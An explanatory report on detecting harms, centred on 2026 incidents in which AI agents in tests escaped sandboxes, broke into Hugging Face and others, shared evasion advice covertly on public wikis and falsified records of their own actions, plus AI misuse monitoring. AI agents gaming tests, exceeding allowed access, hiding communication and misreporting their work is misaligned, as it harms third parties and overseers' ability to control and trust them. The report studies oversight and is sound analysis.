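The engineers had found a discrepancy but did not know its cause. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but the California regulator tested the recalled cars and still found excess emissions. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve the 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The software recognised the laboratory test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, beginning with the 2009 model year.

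Outsiders first noticed the problem, about five years after the first affected cars went on sale, and regulators who could keep a product off the market identified its cause. Neither group would have been enough alone. We can't tell from one success how many defects outside researchers miss, and these engineers were not looking for cheating. But they could get the cars without the manufacturer's permission and compare their measurements with a legal limit, two advantages that any outside tester would want.

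### Computer security: who notices a break-in

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates computer break-ins for the organisations affected and has figures going back to 2011 on how those organisations found out. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its investigations from 2025. Mandiant also measured detection lag, which it calls "dwell time", as the number of days an attacker was in the system before detection.

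| How the organisation learned of the break-in | Share of cases, 2025 | Median detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or software noticed | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside organisation told it | 34% | 26 days |
| The attackers told it | 14% | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days |

The outside organisations include police forces, security companies and business partners. When attackers reveal a breach themselves, they usually do so with a ransom note. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, victims learned of the breach from the attackers 44% of the time, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Spies have no reason to send a note, and the median espionage case went unnoticed for 122 days. How long a breach goes undetected therefore depends on the attacker's purpose as well as the quality of the victim's defences.

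Internal teams probably catch the easier intrusions early, which leaves outsiders with those that the victim's defences missed. The 17-day difference in the table therefore doesn't show that an organisation's own monitoring is faster than outside help. Without the outsiders, many of the intrusions they found would have gone on for longer.

In 2011, organisations found only 6% of the break-ins themselves, and the median time to detection was 416 days. The share they found themselves reached 62% in 2017, fell to 37% in 2022 and recovered to 52% in 2025. Although that share was lower in 2025 than in 2017, the median time to detection dropped from 101 days to 14 over the same period. Attackers who announce themselves may account for some of the drop in detection time.

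All these figures describe organisations that hired Mandiant. The sample therefore leaves out many companies that ejected an intruder within the hour and had little need for investigators, as well as many that never noticed a break-in. This makes 52% an unreliable estimate of the share of all break-ins that victims detect.

### What carries over to AI

The hospital studies offer the most useful lesson for AI companies. Reviewers screened a sample of records for warning signs, passed the suspicious cases to physicians, and found about seven times as many harmful events as staff had reported. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every prompt and reply, and software can read far more of that log than a team of nurses could. The closest AI equivalent so far is the review of transcripts in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems outside their tests. Reviewing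 a random sample would be especially valuable because it can reveal harms that nobody has thought to write a filter for and help the company estimate how common they are.

Even complete logs don't help investigators once they have been deleted. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted an average of 393 days, while organisations typically kept logs for 90 days, so investigators could no longer see how the attackers had got in. An AI company that deletes conversations after a few months, perhaps for good privacy reasons, will have the same problem when it investigates a fraud that unfolded slowly.

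A chatbot's log also contains less about outcomes than a medical record, which normally covers both the treatment and what happened to the patient over the following days. The log can show that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether the user took it. Nearly all harm from chatbots happens after the conversation. Hospitals have the same problem on a smaller scale. In HHS OIG's first study, about 5% of the events went unreported because symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home, and administrators thought their systems were unlikely to catch such cases unless the patient came back.

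The person harmed by AI misuse may not be a user. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a company with an intruder in its network has its own money and secrets to protect. The retired teacher in the invented investment fraud has no account with the chatbot company. She is more like someone who breathed the exhaust of a Volkswagen. The car's owner had no cause to complain, and the people who breathed the fumes could not trace them to a particular model, so outsiders had to measure the emissions.

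Parts of the aviation system would transfer easily to AI. An independent body could collect accounts of near misses, remove the names and warn rival companies, which the United crew had no way to do. The immunity would be harder to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no such licence. They are more likely to fear for their jobs, as corporate whistleblowers do, and a regulator's promise of immunity would not stop their employers from punishing them.

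AI also has no general equivalent of the emissions limit. Suppose outside researchers find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 medical conversations. The company could reply that doctors make mistakes too, or that the researchers' questions were unrealistic, and there is no agreed threshold to settle the argument. The company could also change the model the next day, and then nobody outside could repeat the test. Even hospitals, which have far more experience of measuring harm, disagree about what counts as harm, and HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies work with other organisations to align the definitions.

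## How the escaped-agent incidents of 2026 came to light

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and posted thousands of messages on public websites while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. Neither company intended this, so the incidents were AI failures.

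Several of the parties involved have published dated accounts, so who noticed what, and when, can be worked out. Most of the cases came to light only because somebody had disclosed an earlier one. News of a break-in at the company Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records and independent researchers to search the web.

### Three early signals at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test OpenAI had given them to measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet.

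OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, according to the company's technical report on the incident. The first was around 26 May, when agents in training found a way onto the internet. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the forbidden access and saw that agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared server, which they had been doing for two weeks.

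On 27 June, security software raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert may have seemed less urgent because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

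The third signal came after the agents overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated an alert the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning.

OpenAI had therefore noticed the problem and knew which test was responsible before any agent broke into Hugging Face, but escalation failed. The company admits that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office complains that the company allowed evaluations to continue after each of the three signals. This is a little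 harsh, because OpenAI did interrupt the tests in July, but the interruption lasted about two days and the agents soon found another way out.

OpenAI now has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that is easier to claim after investigators have reconstructed the attack. An alert alone may also change nothing, as the alert of 27 June showed. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the software.

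### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so its detection lag was between two and five days. The company used language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. It then fixed the vulnerability, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

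Hugging Face could tell from the attacker's behaviour that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model it was. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. When they sent this material to commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers.

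On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about agents attacking the company's internal systems, but nobody yet had reason to connect this with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its records.

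Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the break-in nine days after it began, when they compared what they had found. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server address by itself. OpenAI might have found the break-in in its agents' transcripts, but it had not been looking for one. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, it described the agents' activity in May and June. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out that activity date by date.

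### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

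In all three incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about its setup. The earliest incidents dated from April, so their records had gone unread for about three months.

Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had a better chance of noticing because hundreds of agents attacked it over a weekend, whereas Claude worked alone and used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An organisation with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring too, so victims who are easy to break into are probably also the least likely to find out. This makes the AI company's own records more important.

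PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, was much faster. In one of the three incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company. PyPI's detection was the fastest in any of these cases, but it did not reveal that the package came from an AI company's test. Anthropic supplied that information after its review.

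The review had also missed an incident. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. In those transcripts, before METR had reported anything, they found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

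Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search recovered every case Anthropic already knew about, so its result is good evidence that those records contain no other large break-ins. It does not rule out milder incidents, and it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure. Anthropic separately tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, which would have missed the PyPI incident because it treated Claude's repeated claims to be in a simulation as true. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake with a case that nobody has found yet.

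Anthropic could tell immediately which models were responsible, but its explanation of their behaviour changed. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, largely because Claude had reasoned that its targets were simulated. By early September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. Disclosing the incidents quickly helped the victims, who needed to replace stolen credentials, but it meant that Anthropic published an explanation it later withdrew.

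These searches covered only records Anthropic held. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the PyPI case.

### A German wiki as a message board

On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had been largely dormant for years. The agents were answering research questions under a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers and advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions. Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, later reconstructed the events from the wiki's public records. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their timeline.

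A moderator was the first to notice the posts, on 2 June, nine days after they began, and deleted them as spam. The moderator had little reason to suspect an AI company. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. As the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst at the start of July.

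The researchers found the wiki in late August. The Hugging Face break-in had made them wonder whether other agents had left traces on the web. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of websites where a program with limited web access might still be able to write, then checked its suggestions. The posts had been public for three months, but nobody outside OpenAI is known to have connected them with the company before this search.

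About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names alone are weak evidence because an agent can call itself anything. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other organisations. The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees, which are harder to explain if the company had no connection to the posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers still regarded the link to OpenAI as an educated guess. OpenAI confirmed it after they published.

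It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) on 4 September, the same day as the researchers' report. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The officials had kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

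Judging from the server logs, some employees may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down, which would mean the company first knew in June. But the training run might have ended for another reason. Even if an engineer stopped it, executives might not have heard until August, much as OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board in the Hugging Face case.

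### OpenAI's reply

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. The spokesperson added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

OpenAI then confirmed the incident and explained why it had not announced it. It had classified the agents' behaviour as misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Until then, it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" (quoted by SiliconANGLE) and reported it in research publications. The Hugging Face break-in had instead gone through the company's security process, and became public the day after OpenAI recognised its role. OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing misalignment, and promised to publish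 a framework within weeks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) accepted part of this argument. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a dormant wiki full of agents' messages did not clearly count as either. The problem with OpenAI's approach is that its own staff classified the incident, and their choice determined whether outsiders would hear about it promptly. The people who ran the wiki had reason to want to know who was filling their pages, even if they had no theory of misalignment.

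Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI about other cases before the story broke. Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company after the Hugging Face breach, and Ryan later said that it had refused to answer. Casar was more precise in a follow-up letter, citing a footnote in OpenAI's reply that acknowledged earlier activity in May but complaining that the company had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when, so European officials may have known before the public did.

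Accounts of the incident also give different figures for its size. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages from agents using 3,700 different names. These figures may be compatible, because one edit (a saved change to a page) can add several messages. The figure of 13,000 edits covers only the busiest week. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about "nearly 20,000" messages on public websites in general. None of these figures measures the damage, which for DseWiki's operator was mainly hours of cleaning up.

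### Volunteers find more sites

The researchers published their data with the report, and other people used it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that appeared there. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online volunteer group. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the group traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class.

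Reuters compared the findings of six individuals and groups, three of whom had shared their work with it privately. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed sites. Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported on 9 September that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18 and Von Arx's group had counted 23. The lists overlap, so adding them would count many sites more than once. The investigators used different kinds of match, such as identical strings of text or attempts to answer the same obscure question about cancer rates in Iowa, so their different totals are not surprising.

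The evidence for these sites is weaker than for DseWiki. Most finds are a handful of posts, and Axios noted that volunteers had not linked most of them to any company. Volunteers can read an agent's posts but cannot see who was running it. OpenAI can check its own logs, but it did not directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites. It said a wider review had so far found nothing "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face".

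That may be true, but the owners of the smaller sites would still be uninformed. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Several other owners did not answer Reuters' messages, so we don't know whether they had noticed anything. A search based on matching text is also much less likely to find agents that used different names and phrases from those on DseWiki, or that wrote on pages search engines don't index.

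### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine part of its records. On 29 July it agreed that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, would investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

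These numbers came from records that no outsider could have collected from the web. The three investigators received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could have left out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the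 agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the relevant week. Because most of the transcripts had small gaps, the investigators estimated that they held slightly more than 90% of that activity.

The agreed review period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore did not study the internet access in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell within the review period, but the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The review was also unlikely to find the German wiki, because most of that activity had ended by 22 June and left its traces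 elsewhere.

Within the agreed period, the main difficulty was the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The examples they found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

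OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they marked in the text. They praised the company's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Critics whom Nolan interviewed or cited were less satisfied. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies can refuse them access next time.

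Krueger's concern is reasonable, although the published review contains no clear sign that the investigators softened their findings. They described embarrassing behaviour in detail and listed the questions they could not address. The restrictions on dates and subject matter weakened the review more visibly, because they excluded the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response to them. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms with METR for its own incidents. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an optional extension, and METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

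### Who found each case, and how long it took

The lags below run from the start of the activity to each step. Some are approximate because the companies published only a month or a rough date.

| Case and start | First notice | Attribution | Escalation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI, 12 May | OpenAI team, about 14 days | OpenAI, about 14 days | Weak: responders let a test continue on 27 June, and leaders did not grasp the problem in early July | OpenAI, 85 days |
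| Hugging Face break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face, 2 to 5 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face together, 9 days | Hugging Face told law enforcement within 5 days | Hugging Face, 5 days; OpenAI named itself after 10 |
| Three Claude break-ins, earliest in April | Anthropic's review, about 3 months; PyPI removed one package in about an hour | Anthropic, about 3 months | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day the review began and told the victims it could reach 4 days later | Anthropic, 3 to 4 months |
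| Fourth Claude break-in, January | Anthropic staff preparing records for METR, about 7 months | Anthropic, about 7 months | Anthropic widened its search and notified those affected | Anthropic, about 8 months |
| DseWiki posts, 24 May | Moderator, 9 days; outside researchers, about 3 months; OpenAI's date unknown | Researchers inferred the source after about 3 months; OpenAI confirmed it in September | OpenAI reported to the European Commission on an unknown date | Researchers and Reuters, 103 days |
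| Posts on further sites, May to July | Outside researchers and volunteers, roughly 2 to 4 months | Incomplete: volunteers had linked few sites to a company | OpenAI began a wider review | Researchers and journalists, roughly 2 to 4 months |

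## What AI companies' own monitoring catches

The agents that escaped in 2026 were working inside AI companies' own tests and training runs. Customers misuse the same models, and the company that runs a model is often the only party that can see it happen. Through monitoring, companies have found spies, scammers and weapons engineers using their models. But false alarms far outnumber real ones, and when an alarm is real, the company usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone.

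### From a blocked request to a ban

In May 2026, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The case went through most of the steps of a misuse investigation. It appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The company normally starts by logging each prompt and reply, along with account details such as the email and network addresses. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then scans the traffic for forbidden subjects. In this case it detected a plan for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants wanted to find and engineer mutations that enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain.

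Although the classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic's staff reviewed the request and noticed that civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. The staff opened an investigation and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations by sending their traffic through American servers.

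Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days, and later programmed the service to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic published the case in September, it did not name the country or the institutions because it could not say that the scientists intended harm.

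Only the AI company holds much of the evidence in these cases. For example, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and came back within hours to ask why it had failed. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to piece together evidence of such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. The company also sees requests its model refused, drafts nobody sent, and technical links between accounts that look unrelated to outsiders.

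An AI company may also see a propaganda campaign while someone is still planning it, whereas a social media platform usually notices it when the posts are already circulating. Once the campaign goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and depends on public sources and other companies to learn whether anyone read the posts.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Both figures depend on how many investigators each company employs and what they look for, so they don't measure how much misuse there is. Anthropic also selects notable or new cases to publish, so readers can learn little from them about ordinary misuse.

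OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations, including a Cambodian scam network that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan. OpenAI may have left the account active to watch it, or may not have noticed it. The campaign seems to have reached almost no one, since the most popular of its videos that OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had four views.

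OpenAI has since published two more reports on propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese accounts, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

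The operations that Anthropic found were often larger. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 fictitious people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 users chatted with these fake people in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission, and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the company.

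Anthropic has a commercial reason to pursue companies that copy its models, and OpenAI has one to expose campaigns against data centres. Some of the accounts in OpenAI's second Chinese case belonged to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked user data. Outsiders cannot check the logs behind the companies' findings, though these interests don't make the findings false.

Google can also find misuse by examining malicious software. In June 2025, its security researchers identified PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that sent requests to Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. In February 2026, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning.

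### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days, its investigators found that someone was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

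The attackers chose the targets themselves. They built software that divided each break-in into small technical tasks, and they told Claude it was working for a security firm testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

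Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It published the case in November, about two months after it first detected the activity. A victim with good defences could have noticed the break-in on its own network, but would have had trouble connecting it with attacks on about 30 other organisations. Anthropic could connect the attacks because they all ran through its model.

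Anthropic did not say what had first drawn its attention or when the campaign had started, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Security researchers also complained that the account contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic included such indicators for many of the operations in its 2026 report. By then it had found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that sets up much of the process.

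### How many cases began with an outside tip

The table counts the misuse cases in three of these reports by how the company says it first learned of them. Each separately described group or study counts as one case, and the totals exclude distillation.

| Report and subject | Cases | Outside tip | Company's own detection or investigation | Origin not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026: influence operations | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
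| Anthropic, September 2026: conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: biology | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: hacking, surveillance and scams | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 3 | 12 | 31 |

The companies say what prompted the investigation in only 15 of the 46 cases, and outsiders supplied the first lead in three of those. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a Kenyan campaign after noticing that a banned operator had returned to OpenAI's platform. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to investigate Russian propaganda in Africa.

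We can't conclude that companies find four-fifths of their cases themselves, because the 31 unexplained cases could have a very different mix and the line between an outside tip and an internal investigation is blurred. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company identifies suspicious activity through its own tools and enforcement team, but also through intelligence partners and public sources. An investigation prompted by a newspaper article could therefore count as internal. Adding a sentence to each case on where the first lead came from would take the companies very little effort, and they could leave out the name of any source who needed protection.

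### Reports of child abuse material

Companies can usually choose whether to disclose the misuse they find, but American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. The company said it had expanded its capacity to review such material and that more of its products now accepted images, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more abuse.

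The national totals are even harder to interpret. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models. Those images were not evidence that Amazon's customers had used AI to make anything. NCMEC also said that the police could not act on Amazon's reports because the company gave too little information about where the images came from.

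### Why most alerts are false

Serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one run in 100,000 is bad, where a run is a single conversation or task. The classifier catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million runs, 100 are bad, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs. Only 99 of some 10,100 alerts are real, or about one in 100. In general:

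share of alerts that are real = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *s* is the share of bad runs the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the 10,100 alerts take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. A classifier that caught every bad run would add only one real case. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about one alert in 11 would then be real.

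Reviewers also learn to expect false alarms, because so few alerts turn out to be real. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring how carefully a reviewer reads. Managers could instead test reviewers' attention by mixing known bad cases in with the incoming alerts, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

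Anthropic has described something similar in its training of new models, where automated monitors look for flawed training tasks. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use too long. Problems are much more common in these tasks than in the example above, and Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks during a month-long freeze. Reviewers of customer accounts probably see a lower share of real problems, so they may well make the same mistake more often. The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June had at least investigated the alert.

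Companies can reduce the problem by judging accounts instead of single runs. With the same classifier, an innocent user with 1,000 runs sets off one false alarm on average, while a scammer with 50 bad runs among 1,000 sets off about 50 alerts. This is one reason OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour. Another is that no classifier could judge a single translation request correctly 99% of the time.

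But a crime novelist or a security tester may also set off 50 alerts, and a careful operator can spread the work across several accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Narrowing the search to suspicious groups of users also helps, though it still finds mostly innocent work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

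### Tumbler Ridge: a detection that the police never heard about

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge killer, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided the messages did not meet its threshold for a referral.

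Anyone judging this decision now knows what happened afterward, which the employees did not. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content, and ten of their owners are planning an attack. If it refers them all, the police also receive the names of 9,990 people who were writing fiction, venting or joking. Armed officers could show up at some of their homes. OpenAI cited privacy and the harm from unnecessary police involvement as reasons for its high threshold for referrals. Users who fear a referral may also move to a model that nobody monitors.

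However, a referral doesn't have to lead to a visit. The police can first check the name against their own records, which mattered in this case because officers had been to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI had the violent messages and the police knew about the guns, but neither had both. A company that sees only conversations is badly placed to judge whether a threat is credible, which is a good argument for a lower referral threshold where the police can check quietly.

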